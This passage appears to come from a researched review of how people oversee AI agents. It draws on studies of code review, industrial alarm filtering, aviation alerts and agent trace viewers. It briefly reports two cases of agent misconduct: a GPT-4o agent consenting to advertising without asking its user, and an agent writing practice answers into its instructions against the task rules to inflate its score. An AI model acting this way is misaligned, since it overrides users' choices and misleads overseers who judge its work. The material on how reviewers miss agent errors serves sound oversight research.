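| Agent's code | Supplied checks | Tasks with a usable outcome | What participants found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Passed | 72 | No defect to find |
| Silent defect | Passed | 71 | Targeted checks led to recognition in 30 (42%); participants resolved 28 in all (39%) |
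| Visible failure | Failed, with a comment exposing the problem | 71 | Readily identified; no rate given |

A resolution rate for the visible failures would be a poor measure of how well people notice problems, because the comment exposed the problem and participants could not move on until the checks passed. The silent defects measure what people find without such help.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three meanings of oversight. Perceived oversight is how well people think they checked, measured by their ratings. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check, such as reading the code, returning to the requirements or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they found the defect and fixed it.

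By the behavioural measure, participants did well. In 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. Yet 43 defects remained in the finished work, and the logs show where each attempt ended:

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the given example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
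| Produced output that exposed the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |

In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To choose this more useful test, participants had to think about how refunds could go wrong. Some instead made a general request that the agent "check the code", which left that thinking to the agent.

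In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced output that showed the error, although they could have read the faulty function in the editor. Some defects were much harder to see than others. Nine of 12 participants resolved the billing defect, but only one of 12 resolved a defect in a task that merged overlapping class times. The agent had written `<=` where the code needed `<`, so a class ending at ten o'clock merged with one starting at ten. The extra character is very easy to overlook, and it affects the result only when one class ends exactly as another starts. Haste does not explain the difference, because participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on this task and 6.1 on the billing task.

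Participants' confidence was almost no guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it. People who always rate themselves highly may check no better than those who give low ratings, but someone who feels they checked less carefully than usual is often right.

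Participants also spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing and retesting the code, so the gap exaggerates how much reading slowly helps. Participants spent about 62% of their time not typing when they resolved the defect, compared with 43% when they did not. They may have been reading or thinking during those pauses, but thought and distraction look the same in a log.

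Eye movements did not reliably show whether a participant would catch a defect. Across all participants, successful tasks had fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze) per minute, but among the 16 who caught one defect and missed the other, successful tasks had more. The researchers measured general features such as the rate of fixations, which cannot show whether someone understood a particular line. A programmer can look at `<=` and see nothing wrong, just as the pilots looked at VNAV ALT and did nothing about it.

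### What made people look harder

After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. In the second round they resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognised defects more often. One participant, who had failed a task after feeling sure of all three, reported starting to suspect a trap and checking more thoroughly. In SEEV terms, seeing their results raised participants' expectancy. Practice with the tasks may also have helped.

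A visible failure seemed to have a similar effect for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. A single success may have been enough to restore their trust. However, those 11 defects came from only six people, and the overall rate barely differed before and after participants first met a visible failure (about 39% and 40%). Dissanayake and colleagues treat the short-lived effect as suggestive.

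The experiment may overstate how often people catch a silent defect in ordinary use. The agent produced bad code in four of the six tasks, and participants had only one function to inspect each time. Someone reviewing a long trace who has just read 139 correct steps has less reason to suspect a fault and much more to search. On the other hand, one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort, and people do sometimes skip checks deliberately for that reason. People might look harder at work that could cost them money.

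An agent can also make mistakes on websites designed to mislead users. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested people, agents, and people supervising an agent against 16 kinds of manipulative web design, known as dark patterns. In one case, an agent powered by GPT-4o had to subscribe to a content creator. The page's wording made it seem necessary to consent to personalised advertising, so the agent ticked the consent box without asking the user.

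Supervisors could watch the agent, interrupt it and take over. Their oversight helped the agent avoid more of the manipulative designs, but not all of them. Participants using a split-screen display narrowed their attention and missed some of the agent's actions, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. Magentic-UI also splits its screen, so a user reading the text updates may miss the agent ticking a box in the browser. Putting both panes on one screen makes switching between them easier, but a person can still read only one at a time. Newer agents may fall for fewer of these designs than the 2025 models did, but watching two moving panes would be just as hard.

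### From mode labels to free text

Of 20 pilots, 16 failed to correct a wrong mode, even though they were trained and had fixed codes to read. The user of an agent seems to have a harder task, with new sentences and commands to read in every run, and should not expect to do better by looking carefully.

The failure rate itself does not apply to people reviewing finished runs, because the pilots were flying while they monitored and could not go back over earlier labels. The situation of a user watching a live run in a split screen is much closer to the pilots'.

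Free text could also solve a problem the pilots had. A mode code is quick to recognise, but pilots have to know what it implies. When a 747's automatic throttle displays HOLD, for example, it has stopped managing the aircraft's speed, but a newcomer could easily think the opposite. The nine pilots would have learned what VNAV ALT meant for their flight from a sentence such as "the aircraft will not descend at the planned point". An agent can write sentences like that about its own steps, but they may be wrong. "Archived all invoices more than two years old" is easier to understand than the command, but it would have misled the reviewer.

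Both groups needed to understand the work they were checking. The pilots had read thousands of labels on the display, yet many did not understand what a mode would do. Among the programmers, beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people respectively, so the percentages are rough, but the trend was statistically significant. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so someone who has used agents every day for a year may be no better at catching a faulty command than a colleague who has never used one but knows the language the command is written in.

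Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with other evidence to find out whether a person has understood what they looked at. This evidence includes what the person says, knows about the system and, above all, does next. The same approach would work for traces. A reviewer who has understood the invoice command will check whether any old invoices are still in the folder, while one who has only read it will probably move on to step 141.

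## Sorting, grouping and suppressing entries

Alarm software can apply rules that remove repeated alarms, suppress alarms that follow from a known cause, rank alarms by priority or group them by equipment before an operator reads the list. The same operations could make a long action trace short enough for a person to check. But whoever writes the rules has to decide in advance what the reader will need, and in an unexpected event a hidden entry may be the important one.

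In this invented example, a pump stops and the operator receives six alarms in half a minute:

```
10:02:05  pump 412 stopped
10:02:07  line 412 flow low
10:02:11  line 412 flow low
10:02:16  line 412 flow low
10:02:18  line 412 pressure low
10:02:35  tank 7 level high
```

### Removing repeats

The flow alarm appears three times because the reading keeps crossing its limit, and each dip below it adds a line. Engineers call this a chattering alarm and usually stop it with a deadband or a delay. With a deadband, the reading has to recover by a set margin before the alarm can clear and sound again. If the alarm sounds below 50 litres a minute and the deadband is 5, a flow that wobbles between 48 and 52 produces only one alarm. With a delay, the reading has to stay beyond its limit for some seconds before the alarm sounds. A deadband would cut the example to four lines.

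A few alarms often fill most of a list. Hollifield reports that 10 to 30 alarms commonly account for 60% to 80% of all occurrences. On one system, two alarms made up half the total, with about 48,000 occurrences in 30 days. Across 15 improvement projects at power plants, chattering alarms accounted for 52% of occurrences.

A 10-second delay also hides any real disturbance shorter than 10 seconds. Repetition can be a clue, since a flow that keeps dipping may mean a valve is sticking. A single line with a count, such as "flow low (3 times)", saves space and keeps that clue but omits the time of each dip.

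### Suppressing alarms with a known cause

The low flow and low pressure in the example probably result from the stopped pump, so a cause-and-effect rule would remove both. O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2000) describe this rule and several others in *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The table gives three of these rules, with an example of what each could hide.

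| Rule | What it removes | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Plant state | A low-pressure alarm during start-up, when low pressure is normal | A leak that also keeps the pressure low |
| Several limits on one reading | The "high level" alarm once "very high level" is active | When the level first began to rise |
| Cause and effect | A low-flow alarm after a pump stops | A blocked pipe that would reduce the flow anyway |

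If the pipe in the example had also broken, the low-pressure alarm might have been the first sign. The rule would have removed that alarm because the stopped pump already seemed to explain it.

The NRC report distinguishes filtering, which makes the removed alarms unavailable, from suppression, which keeps them on a separate display that the operator can open. Suppression is safer, but operators will look there only if they suspect something is missing.

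These rules can shorten a list drastically. In a simulator study described in Chemical Processing, an unimproved system produced about 250 alarms, while a system that adjusted its alarms to the state of the plant produced about five. The operators had to detect a faulty valve while still dealing with an equipment shutdown. Suppression should help most in situations like this, because the expected effects of a shutdown can hide the signs of a second fault.

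The NRC report describes an experiment by the Electric Power Research Institute that supports this idea. The experimenters suppressed the alarms that normally follow a reactor or turbine shutdown. Operators then missed half as many unusual alarms as they did with a typical tile display, a panel on which every alarm has its own fixed window. But one operator objected that the timing of some ordinary alarms helps a crew understand what is happening.

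### Twelve nuclear operators in a simulator

O'Hara and his colleagues tested whether operators work better with shorter alarm lists. They recruited 12 professional operators from the Loviisa nuclear power station in Finland, who worked in pairs on a full control-room simulator at Halden in Norway. Each pair handled 16 disturbances, half simple and half complex, under eight different alarm arrangements.

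Some arrangements kept every alarm, some removed nuisance alarms, leaving about half, and some also removed redundant alarms, leaving about a quarter. The system either suppressed the removed alarms until an operator asked for them or silently moved them to separate low-priority screens. The experimenters also compared three displays: about 1,400 alarms as tiles on eight screens, a smaller set of important tiles with a message list, and a message list with important alarms drawn into diagrams of the plant.

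Every crew detected the disturbances and handled them effectively. The alarm arrangements did not significantly affect an index of how well the plant was running at the end. A second score compared what the operators did with what experts thought they should do. With the mixed display, crews averaged 76 on this score when a quarter of the alarms remained and 68 when half remained. But they scored about the same with the full list as with the shortest one. If removing alarms had helped steadily, the full list should have produced the lowest score, and the NRC report calls the result puzzling.

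In simple scenarios, crews scored higher with tiles alone (88) than with the mixed display (75). In complex scenarios, they scored slightly higher with the mixed display (73) than with tiles alone (70). With suppression, crews were more aware of the situation early in a disturbance and less aware later than with the separate low-priority screens. The experimenters ran many statistical tests and used a lenient threshold (p < 0.1), so some of these differences may be due to chance.

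The researchers considered whether a flaw in the experiment had hidden larger effects and concluded that the effects really were small. All the arrangements were well designed, and the crews also had trend graphs and plant diagrams. When the message list filled up, many operators stopped reading it and used the tiles instead. These conditions may explain the small effects, but an experiment with six crews could also have missed moderate differences.

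The operators' opinions were much clearer than their scores. All 12 ranked the full list last, and 10 ranked the shortest list first. Ten also preferred suppression to the separate low-priority screens, which they thought might distract them or lead them to read the wrong list. They still wanted access to the suppressed alarms, because after a reactor shutdown they use the expected alarms to check that everything happened as it should.

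None of them identified any important information that the rules had removed. They could judge this to some extent because two of the arrangements still showed the removed alarms on the separate screens. Several still worried that the strictest rules might remove something important in another event. One said he preferred the shortest list only on the assumption that its logic was completely correct.

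Earlier experiments on shorter lists also gave mixed results. In one from 1985, filtering out half the alarms had little effect on performance. Crews detected 81% of events that came early in a scenario but only 51% of those that came late, and filtering did not fix this. In tests by Mitsubishi in the late 1980s, crews using a system that reduced high-priority alarms identified the first fault no faster, but detected a second fault sooner in three of four scenarios. Shorter lists may therefore help people notice a second problem, but not reliably.

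### Ranking by priority

Ranking keeps every alarm but moves the urgent ones to the top. Engineers usually set priorities in advance, based on how serious the consequences would be and how soon the operator has to act. In the pump example, "tank 7 level high" might come first, because an overflow could be more serious than the loss of a pump that has a spare. The operator would then read about the most urgent danger before its likely cause.

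A list grouped by priority helped the Louisiana State students when they faced 20 alarms in 10 minutes, but grouping is useful only if few alarms have high priority. *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods* (Guy, 2016), an undergraduate dissertation based on company alarm data, found that high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the standard's percentage limit. If that limit is the usual 5%, then 25% to 30% of the alarms were high priority. With that many, an operator has to search through them much as they would search an ungrouped list.

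On Airbus airliners, the electronic centralised aircraft monitor (ECAM) places red warnings that require immediate action above amber cautions. For many faults it also displays the steps the pilots should follow. When one failure disables other equipment, ECAM marks the original failure differently from its consequences, so the pilots can start with the cause.

Boeing's equivalent is EICAS (engine indicating and crew alerting system). It lists red warnings first, then amber cautions, then less urgent advisories, with the newest message at the top of each group. Pilots can clear cautions and advisories from the screen and recall them later, but they can't clear a warning while its cause remains.

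Both systems hold back some alerts when pilots are busiest. On the Airbus A320, ECAM inhibits most messages from 80 knots on the take-off run until the aircraft reaches 1,500 feet, and again from about 800 feet on the approach until it has slowed to 80 knots on the runway. An engine fire still triggers a warning. EICAS holds back some sounds and lights for lesser alerts during take-off. Abandoning a take-off at high speed can be more dangerous than flying with a minor fault, so designers accept that pilots will learn about the fault a little later.

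ECAM displays a short reminder while the inhibition is active. The nuclear operators would probably have approved of this, because they worried that a colleague might misjudge the situation after someone else had changed how many alarms the system removed. A person who doesn't know which rules are active may think a short list means there are few problems.

### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board, burst about four minutes after take-off from Singapore. Fragments of a turbine disc hit the wing and fuselage and damaged wiring, fuel lines and hydraulics. The pilots first saw an engine overheat message and soon saw many more messages.

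According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's accident investigation, the crew took about 50 minutes to complete the initial ECAM procedures. Five pilots were on the flight deck because two senior captains were aboard for a check flight. Ranking gave the crew a place to start but did not reduce the number of procedures they had to consider.

Each procedure also dealt with a single fault, while the pilots had to consider what the faults meant together. Several messages reported a fuel imbalance. The normal remedy is to transfer fuel between tanks, but the pilots decided against transferring any more because they were unsure whether the fuel system was intact. One of them had gone into the cabin and seen fuel leaking from the left wing. If they had followed the messages mechanically, they might have pumped fuel into a leaking tank.

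The aircraft landed safely in Singapore almost two hours after take-off. The crew had enough fuel and height to take their time, and extra people to share the work. Two pilots near the ground who received the same messages in the same order might not have been able to work through them.

### Grouping by equipment

To group a list by equipment, engineers assign each alarm to an area of the plant, and the display keeps each area's alarms together. An operator can then see that several alarms have a common source, even if unrelated alarms arrived between them. In the pump example, the pump, flow and pressure alarms would form one group. But if tank 7 belongs to another area, the operator might treat its high level as a separate problem.

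The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, a research group that includes plant companies and the control-system maker Honeywell, tested this kind of display in 2007 and 2008. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays*, by four of the researchers, describes experiments with 45 operators from the Secunda plants of Sasol, a South African fuel and chemicals company. Each operator faced six simulated alarm floods lasting 8 to 10 minutes. The floods averaged 110 alarms per 10 minutes, and individual floods contained 32 to 316 alarms.

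An average flood contained only about 30 different alarms. Removing every repeat would have cut the list by nearly three-quarters but still left about 30 alarms in 10 minutes, the rate at which the Louisiana State professionals fell behind.

The researchers compared three displays:

- The traditional display listed alarms in order of arrival.
- The equipment overview added a row of panels, one for each plant area, with the newest alarm at the top of its panel.
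- The time overview gave each area a horizontal row, with the newest alarms on the right, so that an operator could see when trouble began in each area.

Both overviews showed alarms as small symbols. In any of the three displays, including the traditional one, an operator could select an area to limit the detailed list to alarms from that area.

As the alarms arrived, the operators had to identify the affected equipment, the key alarms and the underlying problem. In a two-hour training session, the researchers had taught them to choose an area that needed attention, view only its alarms, look for a pattern, record the problem, and then acknowledge all the alarms in that area at once.

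Operators who followed the strategy more closely scored better on this task, and the benefit was greater with the time overview than with the traditional list. Part of this correlation may reflect better operators choosing better strategies. Many operators went back to their habits from work and read one long list, which made the three displays almost equivalent. Some believed they did better this way because they were unaware of the alarms they had missed, and the training had given them no feedback to correct this impression.

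The journal article *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries through alarm summary display* (Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues, 2014) describes 24 certified operators and only two displays, the traditional list and the time overview. It probably covers one part of the same series of experiments. Operators who used the time overview with the strategy responded to more plant events and gave fewer false responses than those who used the traditional list. Because they had both a new display and a particular way of using it, the comparison does not show how much the display would help by itself.

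The researchers then installed the time overview in a control room for three months. Half the operators at one console and all of those at the other chose it over the traditional display. They asked to keep it, and Sasol adopted a version built on Honeywell's control system. Three of the four researchers had a commercial connection, since they are credited on Honeywell's patent *Alarm trend summary display system and method* (2012). The control-room trial shows that operators liked the display, but only the simulated floods tested whether they understood more with it.

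### Rearranging an agent trace

Repeated entries are the easiest part of a trace to shorten. If an agent opens the same file 12 times, one line with a count can replace the 12 entries. The grouping rule should compare results as well as commands, because the file may have changed between readings. The need for this is even clearer when a test fails and later passes, because the command is the same but the result is the opposite. The line should keep the count because repeated readings may mean the agent is stuck.

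A display could also put actions that are hard to reverse at the top. Such commands appeared about once in every five coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched, so reading them first would take very little time. But a reviewer may stop reading after those. Ranking by reversibility would put the faulty invoice command far down the list, because it only moved files, which anyone could move back.

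Grouping steps by file puts every change to a file in one place, which suits a reviewer who wants to judge the finished work. It works badly for commands that affect many files. The invoice command moved 212 files, so the display would have to repeat it in 212 groups or leave it out of all of them. Grouping by subtask, as Magentic-UI does, avoids this problem. But if a subtask went wrong because of something the agent read during an earlier one, the error and its cause end up in different groups.

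Any rearrangement can hide the order of events, which sometimes determines whether the work was safe. Suppose an agent backs up a database and deletes one of its tables. The company can restore the table from that backup only if the backup came first. A display that puts irreversible actions at the top shows the deletion above the backup, whichever happened first. Step numbers would show the order, but only to a reviewer who thinks to compare them.

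Order also matters for diagnosis. The nuclear operators said that early in a disturbance they mainly needed to know which alarms were active and where, but later they needed the sequence to understand what had started it and how it had developed, so they did not want too many separate lists. Stanton and colleagues point out a similar problem with panels whose alarms stay lit after the operator acknowledges them. When many are lit, it is hard to tell which came last. A reviewer looking for the first wrong step in a trace needs to be able to return to the original order.

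Suppression is the hardest operation to apply to agent traces. Engineers can list what follows when a particular pump stops, but an agent's route varies from run to run, and the same result can have many causes. A "file not found" error may mean the agent mistyped a name, the file never existed, or the agent deleted it 40 steps earlier. A rule that hides such errors as routine would also hide evidence of the deletion.

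Some narrow rules would still work. When a missing software package makes 40 tests fail with the same message, one entry can stand for all 40. A language model could evaluate less obvious cases individually, but it might hide a different kind of step in each run, so reviewers would struggle to learn what to look for. One nuclear operator warned against alarm systems so advanced that operators can't understand what the systems are doing. A language model that selects which steps to hide would have the same problem.

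The plant experiments tested alarms, so their results are only indirect evidence about traces. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people missed errors in a display that groups an agent's actions by plan step, but this alone doesn't show that they would have found more in a chronological list. Crews at Halden could turn to other displays when the alarm list stopped being useful. A reviewer who has only the trace can't do that, so the layout of a trace may matter more than the layout of the alarms did. The Sasol operators returned to their old habits, which suggests that reviewers may also need practice, with feedback on what they missed, before a new arrangement helps them.

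## Catching up on events after an absence

People often start an agent, turn to other work, and come back when it has finished or got stuck. For *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents and found that most reviewed a run after it ended. Others watched the intermediate steps when a task was ambiguous or risky.

Suppose the user with the invoices goes to a meeting and returns while the agent is still working. The folders show that 212 files are now in the archive and the rest are where they were. But the user may also need to know what changed, in what order, and why. The folders don't show what changed, because some files may have been in the archive before the run. Order matters if the agent also emailed the accountant a list of archived invoices, because the list is incomplete if the email went out before the last files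 moved. The user can learn why the agent moved these files and not others only from the command.

A reviewer who has worked out what happened in a run still has to judge whether the work is sound, which means comparing what the agent did with what it should have done. Most experiments on catching up have tested only whether people can work out what happened.

St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, divide recovery from an interruption into four stages. People prepare for the interruption if they can, recall what they were doing, detect what has changed, and work out what the changes mean. St. John and Smallman argue that designers neglect the detection stage because they expect changes to be obvious. When a display shows only the present situation, people have to compare it with what they remember, and they remember few details. An agent's user can check the trace for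 what the agent did instead of relying on memory, but the trace may not record what anyone else did to the same files in the meantime.

### A table of changes

Smallman and St. John developed a display called CHEX (Change History EXplicit) for naval operators who watch for threatening aircraft. CHEX lists each change in a table beside the map, with the time, the aircraft's number and a short description. Selecting a row highlights the aircraft on the map, and users can sort the table by time, aircraft or type of change.

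In *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, Smallman and St. John review their first test of the tool, CHEX, from 2003. Participants had to identify the most threatening changes on a map with 13 or 40 aircraft, both while watching the map and after spending a minute on mental arithmetic. Some had only the map, and others also had CHEX. The rest had the map and a plain table that wasn't linked to it, with or without red circles around the aircraft that had changed.

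With only the map, participants correctly identified 34% of critical changes. They had expected to do better, and their confidence ratings fell by 26% after they tried the task. On the crowded map, participants identified changes 80% faster with CHEX than with the map alone, and 40% faster than with the circles. The plain table also helped, but adding circles to it did not help further. All the circles looked the same, so participants still had to find out what each aircraft had done. The review gives no sample size, so it is hard to judge how reliable these percentages are.

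### Why a fast replay did not help

A replay might help people catch up by showing them what they missed. St. John, Smallman and Manes tested this idea in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (2005) with 35 people, each of whom used one of five displays. Participants watched about 50 aircraft in three 15-minute scenarios, with an average of 36 significant changes in each. The screen went blank five times per scenario, three times for 30 seconds and twice for two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving. To report a change, participants had to select the aircraft and then the attribute that had changed, such as its altitude.

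| Display | What it added to the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | Nothing | 60% of changes reported; 23 seconds per change after an interruption |
| Basic replay | A replay of events since the last interruption began, at 20 times normal speed | 60% reported; 32 seconds |
| Marked replay | The same replay, with a red triangle and a sound at each change | Almost 80% reported |
| Markers | Triangles that stayed on the map until the participant reported the change | Few misses, but the most errors about what had changed |
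| CHEX | The linked table | All changes reported; 10 seconds; the fewest errors |

The times cover only changes that happened while the screen was blank. Participants with the basic replay reported only half of these changes. They were also slower overall than participants who had just the map.

Replaying two minutes at 20 times normal speed takes six seconds, during which the viewer has to spot five or six changes among 50 moving aircraft. The viewer doesn't have to remember the earlier situation, but the speed makes the changes harder to see. The live situation also keeps changing during the replay.

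Participants kept using the replay anyway. They pressed the button 31 to 34 times per scenario, although there were only five interruptions, and used it no less in the last scenario than in the first. St. John and colleagues think it appealed to people because everyone has rewound a video and because it shows events as they happened. People also overestimate how well they notice changes and, like some of the Sasol operators who kept to one long list, may not realize what they missed.

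A fast replay of an agent's run would be even harder to follow. If the agent took 300 steps in 50 minutes, a replay at the same 20x speed would last two and a half minutes and show two steps a second. In the power-station experiment by Stanton and colleagues, people already detected fewer targets when one short message arrived each second.

The participants with markers made many errors because they knew which aircraft had changed but often had to guess how. An agent's user has the same problem when an interface only labels a file "modified".

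CHEX did so well partly because it detected every significant change and listed it in a table, so participants could copy the answers without judging whether the list was complete or what the changes meant. Software can list the files an agent changed just as reliably, but it can't list the mistakes unless somebody has defined them in advance. A table of changes for the invoice task would have an accurate row for each of the 212 moved files but no row for an old invoice that the agent left behind.

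### When the user has other work to do

CHEX has also failed to help. *Supporting dynamic change detection* (2016) describes a test with 51 students at Université Laval in Canada, about half of whom had a copy of the table. The students also had to classify aircraft by threat, judge how soon the hostile ones would arrive, and fire missiles at them.

Students with the table missed 14.9% of critical changes and those without it missed 13.2%, not a significant difference. Those with the table rated their mental load higher (7.2 against 6.3 out of 10), and hostile aircraft hit their ship significantly more often. Eye tracking showed that only about 4% of their fixations fell on the table. They were also more likely to look at a changed aircraft, or its row in the table, without detecting the change.

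This table listed every change, including 25 harmless ones for every eight critical ones, which may have made it less useful than the original. But the same table helped in a second experiment, where 39 other students only had to detect changes. The extra duties in the first experiment are therefore the more likely explanation for its result.

A user who comes back and sets aside half an hour to read the trace is like the second group. One who stops between emails to glance at a list of changes is closer to the first, and may find the list is just another thing to watch.

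After further experiments, St. John and Smallman suggest that people need different displays while they are watching and when they return. During live monitoring, new items may be best in a side panel, where they distract less from other work. When someone returns, catching up is the main task, so showing the new items on the main display may be worth the clutter. An agent interface could do this by opening at the first step the user hasn't seen.

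### Timelines for supervisors of uncrewed aircraft

A timeline shows the order of events without making the user watch them again. *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Scott, Mercier and colleagues, 2006) tested one with nine students, who each supervised four simulated uncrewed aircraft for 35 minutes. The experimenters called them away six times, for about two minutes each time, to look up places on an online map in the next room.

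Some students had a timeline with a symbol for each event. Selecting a symbol opened a picture of the map at that moment. Others had the same timeline and could also play a chosen period at about ten times normal speed. The rest had no timeline. All had a message history.

Students with either timeline detected 90% of events after an interruption, compared with 75% for those without one. Recovery times did not differ significantly. Students with a timeline also made better decisions when only one action would solve the problem, but the evidence is weak. Scott and colleagues call this result significant, although its p-value of 0.102 is slightly above their lenient threshold of 0.1.

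The timelines made no detectable difference to harder decisions (p = 0.816), where the best action depended on what had happened during the absence. In one case, a dangerous area had appeared on an aircraft's route and was drifting south. On the current map, the aircraft could go round either side, but the history showed that north was better. Working out what an event means for the next decision is closer to judging an agent's work than reporting the event is. Scott and colleagues think the display made this difficult because it did not clearly relate past events to the current map. With only nine students in three conditions, though, the experiment could have missed a large benefit.

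Several students found the timeline cluttered. Before acting, they relied mostly on the symbols for threats and targets, and they used the aircraft status symbols only when they had to list every event for the experimenters. A timeline of an agent's run might have a similar problem if it showed file reads as prominently as file deletions.

Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, in *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks* (2014), tested a later version of the timeline for a mission commander who supervises a team of operators. It was interactive and ran on a separate side screen. According to the University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations*, people recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately with it. Unlike mission events such as the appearance of a threat, however, many steps in an agent's trace have no agreed importance.

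### AgentGUI

Two recent experiments used traces from real agents. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that draws each running agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. Users can open a desk to see several views of the run, including a feed of actions, a chart of how long each activity took, and a list of the files produced.

Eight people answered questions about one run in AgentGUI and another in the Hermes Dashboard, the existing viewer for the same agent. In one task the agent trained an image classifier, and in the other it refined the instructions for a model that answers medical exam questions. The runs lasted 19 to 40 minutes. Participants answered 14 or 15 questions about each run, covering the agent's overall activity, its use of time, its output files, its terminal commands, and problems during the run.

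| Measure | AgentGUI | Hermes Dashboard | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 90 seconds | 145 seconds | 0.023 |
| Correct answers | 93% | 80% | 0.031 |

Participants answered all five types of question faster on average with AgentGUI than with the dashboard, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. They saved 59 seconds per question about how time was spent and 74 seconds per question about output files. AgentGUI has a chart and a file list for these questions, whereas dashboard users had to work out durations from the times of messages. Accuracy was not significantly worse for any type of question. Participants also reported lower mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI overall.

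One dashboard score of 50% accounts for some of the gap in accuracy, since the other dashboard scores average about 84%. The quiz also included hints about where to find the relevant information, so it did not test all the work a user must do when returning to an unfamiliar trace. Zhao and colleagues removed one question, which had no correct answer, and accepted more than one reading of two others.

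The experiment measured how well people find facts, although the runs contained faults that would have tested their judgement. In one run, the agent wrote the answers to the practice questions into its final instructions, which the task prohibited. It then scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. In another run of the same task, the agent noticed it was doing this and rewrote the instructions. Participants could have named the output file and the time spent on it without deciding which of these two results to accept.

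### VibeTrace

Yan and colleagues' VibeTrace system draws a coding agent's run as a branching graph. Each action is a symbol whose size and opacity can show how long the action took or how much text the model processed. Failed actions are red. Branches show work the agent handed to subagents, and alternative versions of the run that start where the user redirected it.

Yan and colleagues took ten extracts from real coding sessions and wrote a multiple-choice question for each about what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it. Twenty people who had used coding agents each answered five questions with VibeTrace's graph and five with the ordinary terminal log. They got 95% right with the graph, averaging 44 seconds per question, and 76% right with the log, averaging 100 seconds. Both differences were statistically significant.

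This experiment comes closer to testing judgement than AgentGUI's did, because finding the cause of an error requires more understanding than looking up a file name. But readers who were asked for the cause of an error knew that there was one, and the multiple-choice answers narrowed their search. They also saw only parts of sessions, whereas a returning user has the whole run and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it.

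Eight other people with experience of coding agents used VibeTrace for two longer tasks and then on their own projects. Six of them spent most of their time in the graph panel, judging by their cursor movements. One user returned to a run with three red symbols and opened each of them. One was a failed web search, which was harmless because later searches worked. The other two errors had kept the agent from saving its results, and he learned from its closing summary that it had no permission to write files. The graph led him to these failures, but it would not have marked the faulty invoice command in red.

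### What such small experiments can support

Eight people can be enough to show that a display makes facts faster to find. Zhao and colleagues calculated each person's difference between the two interfaces. If the interfaces were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to go either way, which gives 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns. The smallest possible p-value is 2/256, or 0.008, which occurs only when all eight differences go the same way. The result for questions about the use of time has this p-value, so all eight people were faster with AgentGUI on those questions.

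The size of the benefit is much less certain. Zhao and colleagues describe their participants as few and rather similar, and both agent displays were compared with only one alternative. The favourable tests of CHEX, AgentGUI and VibeTrace were run by their own developers, who chose the comparisons. When another group tested CHEX with a fuller set of duties, the benefit disappeared.

Small samples are even less informative about serious faults that people might overlook. Even if all eight participants had spotted the forbidden answers in the agent's instructions, up to 31% of similar users could still miss them, at the usual 95% confidence limit.

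Measuring judgement also takes more people, because one run can supply 15 questions of fact but only one decision about whether to accept the work. Suppose 40% of reviewers catch a silent defect with an ordinary log, about the rate among the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*, and a better display raises this to 60%. If each person reviewed one run, an experiment would need about 95 people per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Each person could review several runs to reduce that number, but reviewing a full-length trace takes far longer than looking up a fact in it.

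## Whether showing more of the automation's reasoning helps

The tables, timelines and graphs in the interruption experiments helped people find out what had happened. A display can also show why an automated system acted and what it predicts will happen next. Human-factors researchers call this transparency, and many recommend it as a general design principle. Experiments support this advice in some settings, but people who see more of a system's reasoning do not always catch more of its mistakes.

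"Transparency" also has an opposite meaning. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, distinguish "seeing-into" transparency, which makes the workings of automation visible, from "seeing-through" transparency, which makes automation so unobtrusive that people seem to deal with the task directly. Someone who steers a robot arm from another room wants the second kind. They also identify it in the Boeing 737 MAX, whose developers deliberately kept an automatic flight-control function in the background. Two of these aircraft crashed after that function repeatedly pushed the nose down. Human-factors experiments on transparency mostly concern the seeing-into kind.

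### Arguments for and against fuller displays

Someone who supervises an automated system has to decide when to rely on it. If the display shows only a recommendation, they have little basis for judging it except the system's past record. Showing the reasons as well lets them check whether those reasons fit the situation. For example, a commander who knows that an automated planner sent a convoy the long way round because of fog can overrule it once the fog has lifted.

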